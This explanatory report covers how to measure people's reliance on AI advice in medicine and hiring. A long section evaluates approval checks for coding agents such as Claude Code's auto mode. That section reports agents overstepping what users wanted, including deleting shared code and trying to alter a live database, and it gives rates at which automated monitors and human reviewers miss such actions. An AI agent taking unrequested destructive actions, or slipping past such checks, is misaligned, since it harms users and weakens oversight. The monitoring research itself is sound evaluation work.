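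The third doctor scores highest in both mixed tests, but only narrowly, so a total score could easily fail to distinguish her from someone who ignores the AI or someone who accepts everything it says. The trial should therefore report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, and include RAIR and RSR if it recorded first answers.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both errors in one group of 223 dermatologists. The dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 24 sets of images were benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on five of the sets. With the AI, their accuracy rose by only about 1 percentage point, to 65 per cent. They would have reached 79 per cent by accepting every AI answer.

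The dermatologists kept a wrong answer 1,245 times when the AI was right, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 82 times. Their RAIR was 10 per cent and their RSR 86 per cent. A test that used only wrong AI answers would have made them look excellent. But the low RAIR is partly due to the scoring. The dermatologists answered on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (malignant), and the researchers counted anything from 41 to 60 as wrong. Someone who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion had taken the AI's advice into account, but the researchers counted her as rejecting it.

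Dermatologists who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. Raising everyone's trust would probably have helped this group overall, because under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance, but they would also have followed more bad advice.

Doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) relied on AI far more. With a language model's help, 46 doctors improved their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Their RAIR was 64.3 per cent and their RSR 64.6 per cent, so the model still misled them in about a third of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. When a citation supported the model's answer, RAIR rose from 34 to 77 per cent, but RSR fell from 92 to 35 per cent. This suggests that the doctors treated a citation as a reason to believe an answer rather than a way to check it, though answers with supporting citations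 may have differed in other ways.

### Designing a balanced test

A test that detects both errors needs correct AI answers, incorrect AI answers, and a group that works without AI. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a small Japanese trial from 2021 that had all three. Twenty-two doctors read 16 cases, and half the doctors also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case. The list included the right diagnosis in eight cases and omitted it in the other eight. Comparing the two groups shows how much good advice helps and bad advice hurts.

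The 2025 Pakistani trial had no group working without AI. It shows that doctors did worse with flawed recommendations than with error-free ones, but not whether those who scored 73.3 per cent with flawed recommendations would have done better on their own. For example, the AI lowered their score if they would have reached 80 per cent alone, but raised it if they would have reached 65 per cent, even though half of its recommendations contained errors.

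The same graders should also score the AI alone on the same cases. Researchers should calculate this score before inserting any errors, because the altered answers can't be used to measure the real system's accuracy.

Deciding how often the AI should be wrong is harder. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people searching images for targets missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms when the targets became more common. Doctors who see an AI error in every second case will therefore probably catch a larger share of the errors, and reject more correct answers, than doctors who see one in every fifty. Researchers can reweight the results to match the real error rate, but this does not correct for doctors behaving differently when errors are common.

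Using only the AI's natural errors avoids this problem but can leave very little to measure. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 (2.3 per cent). The pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 93 of these, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without it. Only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong, while 477 changed from wrong to right. The pathologists were therefore more accurate overall with the AI, but 12 cases are too few to show which pathologists it misleads or which of its errors are most persuasive.

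An organisation can get around this by spreading a test over months of ordinary work. Suppose the insurer plants one wrong recommendation in every 50 claims. It needs roughly 100 planted errors, or 5,000 claims, to estimate the share a handler catches to within about 10 percentage points. That is five months' work for someone who decides 1,000 claims a month, or two weeks' work for a team of ten if the insurer only needs a team average. The software must stop the planted errors from taking effect. The insurer can use the other claims to measure how often handlers reject correct recommendations.

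The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29 per cent of the errors when the planted rating was off by two points and 55 per cent when it was off by four. A test full of obvious errors would therefore overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. Sampling mistakes the AI has already made is safer than inventing new ones, although the sample will leave out errors that nobody has discovered.

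The experts in that study caught 44 per cent of all planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. With these rates and the costs in the earlier review example, human review would break even at an AI error rate of about 5.7 per cent. This calculation assumes that reviewers act on their objections, which the experts rarely did. They revised 21 per cent of their own ratings where the AI's rating was a planted error, and 17 per cent where it was correct. A test should therefore record the final decision as well as whether the reviewer noticed a problem.

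Participants should not know that the test measures how they respond to AI errors, or how many errors it contains. They can know that the AI makes mistakes, as they would at work. Küper and colleagues told dermatologists that the AI was about 80 per cent accurate, which is realistic only if users of the actual system would receive a similar figure. An employer can tell staff that it sometimes plants errors without saying when. But if the employer punishes people only for missing errors, they will learn to reject more of the AI's answers, including correct ones.

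The same design works for other professions, including programmers who approve commands from AI agents.

### How the doctors compare with other people

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which Mishra and colleagues cite, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to average results across studies with different scoring systems. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

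The combination of person and AI beat both by 0.46 when the person was better alone, but did 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better alone. One set of experiments tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was still below the AI alone. At identifying birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

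The trials by Goh and colleagues and by the British team fit this pattern, since the model did better than the doctors, and doctors who used it did worse than the model alone. The dermatologists' results fit it too. The workflow that Everett and colleagues tested came closer to the AI's score but did not exceed it.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an updated analysis, suggests that newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. It used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the results, or 9 per cent, included a score for the AI alone. The rest could show that AI helped people, but not how much more it could have helped. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so individual figures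 may contain errors.

Some people conclude that doctors should stop checking AI once it outperforms them. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a *JAMA* essay in which Emanuel and three co-authors argue that human checking is likely to make care worse at that point. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of them have financial interests in AI health care.

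The evidence shows that a human check does not always help, but it mostly concerns one way of working. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Other ways of dividing the work between people and AI might do better.

### Showing an answer or delegating part of the task

One alternative is to give the person and the AI different parts of the task. Only three of the 106 experiments did this with a division fixed in advance. Their combined result was 0.22 standard deviations better than the person or the AI alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

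Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested both approaches with online participants and GPT-5-mini, a small language model, using 191 questions on which the model was least confident. In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's 37.7 per cent. Seeing the answers mainly helped people adopt correct ones and did little to help them catch errors. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, which was not statistically significant.

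In the other condition, the model split each question into parts and answered them. People then answered the parts where its confidence was below 80 per cent, and the model combined the answers into a final one. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 points on very hard academic questions and 10 points on factual questions that required searching. It made no difference when the task was to detect deception in conversations. Xu and colleagues think the model divided those conversations by topic, which did not help people judge whether a speaker was being deceptive.

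Each of the three gains comes from about 30 questions or fewer, so their exact sizes are uncertain. They suggest that delegation works best when each part of the task has its own answer. For example, a doctor could examine a patient's abdomen and report whether it is tender, and an AI could then use her finding to rank the possible diagnoses. A trial could compare this arrangement with one in which the doctor sees the AI's diagnosis and decides whether to accept it.

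Any arrangement in which people work with AI may gain little if people are rarely right when the AI is wrong. In Xu and colleagues' larger set of questions, people were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9 per cent. Using the confidence of each to choose between their answers raised accuracy only slightly, from the model's 68.9 per cent to 69.3 per cent.

### What written cases leave out

Goh and colleagues' cases already contained the patient's history, examination findings and test results. In a clinic, the doctor must decide what to ask, notice what the patient leaves out and choose the tests. Written cases therefore remove much of the work where the doctor is likely to know more than the AI. They may also suit language models well, because models learn from text that includes similar cases.

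Researchers disagree about how well AI can diagnose patients from incomplete information. A study led by Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, gave clinical scenarios to 21 language models. With all the relevant information, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time, but the models did poorly at earlier steps such as listing possible diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Science* in 2026. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the model they tested identified 67.1 per cent of diagnoses correctly, compared with 50.0 to 55.3 per cent for doctors, and its advantage was greatest when the least information was available. That study tested reasoning from text, but not whether a model can get the missing information from a patient.

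*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by giving doctors suggestions during simulated spoken consultations, while they were still gathering information, but nobody's health depended on the answer. A doctor with a full waiting room may check the AI less carefully than a volunteer in a trial, or more carefully because she is responsible for the patient. Written cases cannot show which effect is larger.

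They also cannot show whether better answers lead to better health. This remained unclear even when Korom and colleagues studied real patients in Nairobi clinics.

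## Measuring approval rules for AI agents

A doctor in these trials judged a few AI answers in an hour, while a programmer who supervises a coding agent may have to judge dozens. A coding agent is an AI system that does programming tasks by editing files and running commands. An approval rule determines which of these actions it may take without asking. The rule can fail by stopping a safe action (a false block) or by allowing a dangerous one (a missed harm).

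Whether an action is dangerous depends partly on what the user wanted. Deleting a folder is harmless if she asked for it, but may destroy a week of her work if she didn't.

### Who approves each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally left approval decisions to its users. In manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, shows the user the proposed action and waits for an answer. Most new sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second AI model decides instead.

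Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes this automated check. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. The check examines riskier ones, such as most commands, in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second stage uses step-by-step reasoning to review the actions that the first flagged, and allows those it classifies as safe.

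A false block usually sets the agent back by one retry, because the agent is told that the check refused the action and tries another way. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in. A harm that the check misses can be negligible or severe. Incidents Anthropic has recorded among its own staff include an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another that tried to alter a live database.

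### Trading false blocks for missed harms

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Safe actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Full check | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can only release actions, so adding it can never increase false blocks or reduce missed harms. Judging by the percentages, the exchange looks roughly even, since one error falls by about 8 points and the other rises by about 10. But safe actions are far more common than dangerous ones. Suppose that 10 actions in every 10,000 are dangerous, which is an assumption and not a measured rate:

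| Per 10,000 actions | False blocks | Missed harms | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 10 | – |
| First stage alone | about 850 | 0.7 | 1% |
| Full check | about 40 | 1.7 | 17% |

The second stage therefore removes about 810 false blocks and lets through one more harmful action. This is worthwhile unless a missed harm is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block. Using the full check instead of no check is much easier to justify. It prevents 8.3 harms and causes 40 false blocks, so it is worthwhile if a harm is more than about five times as bad as a false block.

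The figure of 780 depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are. If *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, the break-even ratio between the cost of a missed harm and that of a false block is:

(8.5% − 0.4%) × (1 − *p*) / ((17% − 6.6%) × *p*)

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 7,800 |
| 10 | about 780 |
| 100 | about 77 |

An agent that works on a live payment system may attempt more dangerous actions than one that edits a personal website, and each dangerous action may do more damage. Both differences are reasons to use a stricter check.

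The ratio also has to be converted into money, and the result depends on who deals with a false block. If the agent retries at a cost of 10p, the first stage alone is the better choice once a missed harm costs more than about £78. If a programmer is interrupted for two minutes at £1 a minute, the threshold rises to about £1,560. A stricter check is therefore easier to justify when the agent can resolve most blocks by itself. But the first stage alone blocks 8.5 per cent of safe actions, so false blocks would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 safe actions on average, and the user would have to step in. With the full check, this would take about 5,000 safe actions.

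### How much 52 cases can show

The check missed about 9 of the 52 overreaching actions, or 17 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 9 to 30 per cent, so the full check in the example might miss from 0.9 to 3 harms instead of 1.7. The false-block rate is much more certain, at about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, because it is based on 10,000 actions.

The break-even ratio is even less certain, because it depends on the difference between two rates that both come from the 52 cases, a difference of five or six actions. If the second stage really adds 5 points to the miss rate instead of 10.4, the ratio is about 1,600. If it adds 20 points, the ratio is about 400.

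The way Anthropic found the 52 cases may also make the check look better than it is. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the check may be worse at detecting. The 10,000 safe actions all come from one company. By default, the check treats most systems outside the current project as unfamiliar, so its false-block rate may differ at a company with other tools and habits.

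Anthropic describes the 17 per cent as an improvement for users who had switched off all permission prompts, but arguably a step back for those who carefully reviewed every action. The right comparison therefore depends on how carefully people actually review actions.

### People caught 14 per cent of dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this question. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command but never ran it.

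The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
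| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a tester and the check both had to approve every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6 per cent) and let 110 through. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check would have stopped alone. The testers refused 15 per cent of the dangerous commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, so they helped least where the check failed.

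Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them. Some of the fall may instead have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were quicker and less careful from the start.

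Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that prompts may lack the information people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review had contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), earlier research on permission prompts found that showing people a request does not ensure that they understand it.

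People may also be worst at noticing the most serious failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways an agent can depart from what its user expects. The failures that users rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. These ratings are opinions, not measured detection rates, but they give another reason not to assume that reviewers who let minor failures through will still catch the worst ones.

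### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment tested only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, or how often the check would have blocked the safe commands in the same sessions.

In real use, Claude Code's users refuse 3 per cent of permission prompts, which sets a rough upper limit on how often people wrongly block safe actions. If 10 prompts in 10,000 are dangerous and people catch 13.6 per cent of them, only one or two of the 300 refusals stop a dangerous action. If all the other refusals were errors, the false-block rate would be about 3 per cent, more than seven times the check's 0.4 per cent. Many are probably not errors, because a user may refuse a safe command when she has changed her mind or wants the agent to solve the problem differently.

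By the same arithmetic, a 97 per cent approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous actions would approve 99.9 per cent of these prompts. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

The testers were also not working on their own code. A programmer whose own files are at risk may read prompts more carefully, so 13.6 per cent may be too low for her. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a real overreaching action often looks like a reasonable next step, so both people and the check may do worse on real cases. The 89 per cent therefore does not show that the check has improved since the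 March evaluation, when it caught 83 per cent of real overreaching actions.

Anthropic makes and sells the product it tested, and chose which results to publish, but the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is large enough that small flaws in the test's design are unlikely to reverse it. Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's post in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still misses 11 per cent, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

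Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The difference across all sessions could also be smaller, or even reversed, if the safety systems flagged a larger share of auto mode sessions.

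### Harder tests give much higher error rates

Two groups outside Anthropic have tested the check on difficult tasks, where it performed much worse. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scale or risk was not. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Among the 160 that the check reviewed, it missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the safe ones. Across all 253, auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the dangerous ones. Ji and colleagues say that these results do not contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because the two evaluations used very different tasks.

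Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured missed harms and false blocks together. They built 102 dangerous tasks in which the harm was not visible in the command, and paired each with a safe twin that had the same request and command. Because the twins are safe, any block of one is a false block. Claude Code's check blocked 3.9 per cent of the twins, while 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. In a second set of 682 tasks, 14.8 per cent ended in harm with the check and 19.7 per cent with no approval step.

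Wu and colleagues ran both the agent and the check on other companies' AI models, so these rates do not describe the product as people normally use it. They also compared the product with a system of their own. But both studies show that a single pair of error rates cannot describe an approval rule. An organisation whose staff often give vague instructions should expect more errors of both kinds than Anthropic's first evaluation suggests.

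### Comparing rates from different products

Cursor, a company that makes another coding agent, has a similar check. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the check blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews. This figure isn't directly comparable with Claude Code's 0.4 per cent, because it includes correct blocks as well as false ones and covers only reviewed actions, which are a small share of the total. If Cursor's check reviewed one action in ten, it would block 0.4 per cent of all actions.

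An agent's block rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated from all actions or only from those reviewed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 go to an automated reviewer. The reviewer denies 7, and 3 of these end with the agent stopping for the user. The block rate is therefore about 1 per cent of reviewed actions or 0.07 per cent of all actions, and 0.03 per cent of all actions interrupt the user.

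| Product | Blocked | Out of | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.4% | Real actions in a test of false blocks | 17% |
| Codex | about 1% | Reviewed actions, safe or dangerous | 9.7% |
| Cursor | about 4% | Reviewed actions, safe or dangerous | Not published |

The two published miss rates also don't show which check is better, because each company used its own test cases. Cursor's block rate is even less informative without a miss rate, because a check that misses most dangerous actions will block few actions.

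Gomes and McPeak also report that about 7 per cent of chats in this mode lead to at least one interruption. That is a useful measure of inconvenience, but it depends on how long the chats are. If a check had an independent 0.4 per cent chance of blocking each safe action, about 10 per cent of sessions with 25 reviewed actions would contain a false block, compared with 63 per cent of sessions with 250. A block also doesn't always interrupt the user. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, sees at least one block in about 10 per cent of its sessions, but the agent may have resolved many of those blocks without involving anyone.

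### Where human review may still work

Claude Code's users refuse only 3 per cent of individual actions, but they reject 39 per cent of plans. A plan describes all the work the agent intends to do on a task, and the user can ask to see it before the agent changes anything. It usually comes once, at the start. When judging a plan, the user has information that the agent lacks, because she knows what she wants.

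The high rejection rate suggests that people read plans and form opinions about them, but it doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones. Rejecting a plan in Claude Code means asking the agent to keep planning, and the user may just want a simpler design. To find out whether plan review prevents harm, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in some plans, then count how often users object to them and how often they reject sound plans.

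An organisation can also reserve human approval for a few kinds of action. According to Anthropic, administrators and users can require a prompt before actions such as publishing code and leave the rest to the check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. People may read prompts more carefully when they see two a day than when they have already seen 50, but the detection rate was 17 per cent even early in sessions, so showing fewer prompts is probably not enough. The prompt should also state the likely effect of the action, such as which files the agent will delete and whether anyone can restore them.

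Another way to reduce prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its commands can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent. At that rate, 50 prompts would become 8. If configured correctly, the sandbox also limits the damage from actions that people or the check wrongly allow.

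### Reducing both errors together

Making a check stricter or more lenient exchanges one error for the other, but giving it better information can reduce both.

Wu and colleagues showed this with their own system, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the user's files and then shows an AI reviewer what changed. Without this evidence, the same reviewer blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins, and 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the evidence, it blocked 1.0 per cent of the twins, and harm fell to 7.8 per cent. The median time was a little over three seconds both for review without the evidence and for the isolated run and review together.

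Clearer rules can also help. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested AI models on 2,643 invented agent actions, with and without examples of what each rule did and did not cover. With the examples, one model detected 98.2 per cent of risky actions, up from 89.3 per cent, and needlessly interrupted 4.8 per cent of 252 safe actions, down from 30.6 per cent. Detection rose in all 23 models for which Beno had results, and needless interruptions fell in 21. Beno works for a company that makes approval software, and invented actions may be easier to classify than real ones.

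For Claude Code, the simplest improvement is to give the check a list of the systems the organisation trusts. Anthropic says that naming the organisation's code repositories and main internal services resolves the most common false blocks. The organisation should measure missed harms again after such a change, because too broad a list would reduce false blocks by making the check more lenient.

### Auditing an approval rule

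An organisation can estimate its own false blocks with little work. At the rates in the example, the full check blocks about 48 of every 10,000 actions, so a programmer can review them all and decide which were safe. She should judge each action by what the user had asked for at the time, not by whether the agent later found another way.

Missed harms are much harder to find. The check allows about 9,950 actions, of which fewer than two are dangerous. Someone who examined a random 800 of them would probably find none. Examining the actions on which a strict check and a lenient one disagree is more efficient. In the example, the first stage flags about 810 actions that the second stage releases, and about one of these is dangerous. Reviewing this group would uncover missed harms at more than seven times the rate of a random sample. An organisation that cannot see the separate stages could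 silently run its own stricter check and examine what it flags.

This method cannot find dangerous actions that both checks miss, so the organisation also needs to plant some. It should include a similar safe action for each dangerous one, and give the same prompts to the automated check and to the people who would otherwise approve them. The results would show how often people refuse safe actions, which is missing from the August study. They would also let the organisation compare how often manual approval and the automated check allow dangerous actions or refuse safe ones, using its own programmers and their usual work.

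## Measuring bias with and without AI

An employer worried about discrimination may test an AI hiring tool, find that it favours one group of applicants, and stop using it. Whether hiring then becomes fairer depends on the recruiters who take over. If they favour the same group more strongly, dropping the tool makes hiring less fair, and the employer won't know unless it tests the recruiters too.

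### The gap under each arrangement

A fair comparison measures how often each arrangement (human alone, human with AI, and AI alone) makes the correct decision about members of each group. The gap is the difference in this rate between groups. In hiring, a natural rate to start with is the share of qualified applicants in each group whom the employer selects.

Suppose an employer has 2,000 qualified applicants in each of two groups. With invented figures, the results might be:

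| Arrangement | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap | Qualified applicants selected, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters alone | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 2,100 |
| Recruiters who can override the AI | 60% | 48% | 12 points | 2,160 |
| AI alone | 58% | 54% | 4 points | 2,240 |

An auditor who tested only the AI would correctly report that it selects 80 fewer qualified applicants from group B than from group A. But when recruiters work alone, that gap is 300. They select 180 fewer qualified applicants from group B than the AI does alone, and 40 more from group A.

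Human review widens the gap here from 4 points to 12, because the recruiters' overrides add 40 qualified applicants from group A and remove 120 from group B. An employer that tested the AI only before introducing it would miss this increase and report a gap of 4 points.

The gap can also mislead if the employer reports it without each group's rate. Selecting 45 per cent of both groups would close the gap, but group B would do no better than with recruiters alone, and the employer would lose 300 qualified people from group A. The employer should also measure how often each arrangement selects unqualified applicants. If the AI selected 180 more qualified people from group B but also 300 more unqualified ones, it might be more lenient towards that group but no better at recognising who is qualified.

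To make the comparison fair, the employer can test all three arrangements on the same applications, with different recruiters working with and without the AI. The employer needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, but can keep that information in a separate file that the recruiters never see.

Small employers will struggle to measure these gaps. With 2,000 qualified applicants in each group, the AI's 4-point gap has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points. With 100 in each group, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, so the employer could easily miss a large gap.

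### AI interviews and reported discrimination

In the largest experiment on AI in hiring, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, a phone interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the applicant's standardised test results and decided whether to make an offer.

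After an AI interview, 9.73 per cent of applicants received offers, compared with 8.70 per cent after a human one, an increase of 12 per cent. Applicants interviewed by AI were also 17 per cent more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later, so recruiters do not seem to have simply lowered their standards. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected AI interviews to be worse, so a firm that relied on their opinion might never have tried AI interviews.

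The evidence on bias is weaker. In a survey, 5.98 per cent of applicants with a human interviewer said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 3.30 per cent of those with an AI interviewer. Only 14 per cent of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and they rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair overall. Applicants can also feel discriminated against without having lost an offer because of discrimination. *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, from Poets&Quants for Execs, reports no evidence that the human recruiters had discriminated.

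The experiment therefore suggests that applicants experience less discrimination with an AI interviewer, but it does not show that the offers were fairer. To test that, researchers would need to compare offers to equally qualified men and women after each kind of interview. The experiment also cannot show how fair the AI's decisions would be, because the AI made none. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

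### AI scores and the gender gap

Two other studies examined AI that scores applicants. For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job in the United States and asked 507 technology workers to rate the applicants. Each rated two men and two women from 0 to 100.

| What the evaluators saw | Men's average score minus women's |
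|---|---|
| Application with first name | 2.9 points |
| Application with first name and AI score | 1.1 points, not statistically significant |
| Application without name | No significant difference |

The AI's scores showed no significant gender gap either. Evaluators who believed that men are better at web development scored women 5.6 points lower when they saw no AI score, but only 0.6 points lower when they saw one.

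This result is less certain than it looks. The 2.9-point gap was statistically significant and the 1.1-point gap was not, but the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.22). It was significant only at the 90th percentile of scores, which still matters because employers hire from the top. Hiding the names also removed the gap without any AI, so an employer that wants to know whether it needs the AI to reduce bias should test an improved human process as well as its current one.

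The AI also affected who completed an application. Before the interview stage, the researchers told some of the 726 candidates that AI would assess their answers and told the rest that a hiring team would. About 69 per cent of women completed the application when told AI would assess them, compared with 52 per cent when told people would. For men, the rates were about 48 per cent with AI and 60 per cent with people. An audit that begins with completed applications would miss this effect because it leaves out people who were put off by the process. Women made up 29 per cent of those who finished with AI and 22 per cent with people, but that difference was not statistically significant.

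In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with over 3,000 applicants for technology jobs. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI independently scored the same 1,019 interviews. The AI scored women 0.25 standard deviations above men. The recruiters scored men 0.11 standard deviations above women, but this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Shortlists based on the AI's scores contained over 10 percentage points more women.

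These figures don't show which scores were fairer, since either the AI favoured women who were no better than the men or the recruiters undervalued women who were better. To find out, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job, moved out of unemployment or held a senior position.

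Those outcomes support the AI, but they depend on decisions by other employers, who may also be biased. Over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so some of those employers may have relied on the same AI. The AI was also trained on human experts' ratings of more than 125,000 interviews and may reproduce the experts' biases.

In the 2026 study, women and men were about equally likely to continue when there was no interview, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, in which they answered set questions without an interviewer. Telling applicants that AI would assess the recording did not noticeably change this gap, unlike in the 2024 experiment. An employer could therefore introduce an AI that scores women fairly and still lose female applicants because of the interview format.

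Other AI hiring tools have been biased against women. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. Removing gender from the data does not necessarily prevent this, because hobbies and other details on a CV can still indicate it. Avery and colleagues cite several studies in which AI tools reproduced or amplified human bias, and others in which they improved the quality or diversity of hiring. A good result for one tool is therefore little evidence about another.

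### When overrides reduce a disparity

In the invented hiring example, recruiters' overrides made the AI's decisions less fair. Studies of child protection have found the opposite. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score for each family based on government records. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*", compared three arrangements, using cases in which workers were free to choose:

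| Arrangement | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Introducing the tool barely changed the gap, because a rule left the final decision to workers and they often did not follow the tool's scores. Following the scores automatically would have more than doubled the gap.

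The table shows how often the county investigated each group, but not how often investigating was the right decision. The tool alone would have investigated 58 per cent of all children, more than the workers did, and some of its larger gap between groups may come from that lower threshold. As in the bail studies, comparing the tool and the workers at the same overall investigation rate would remove this effect.

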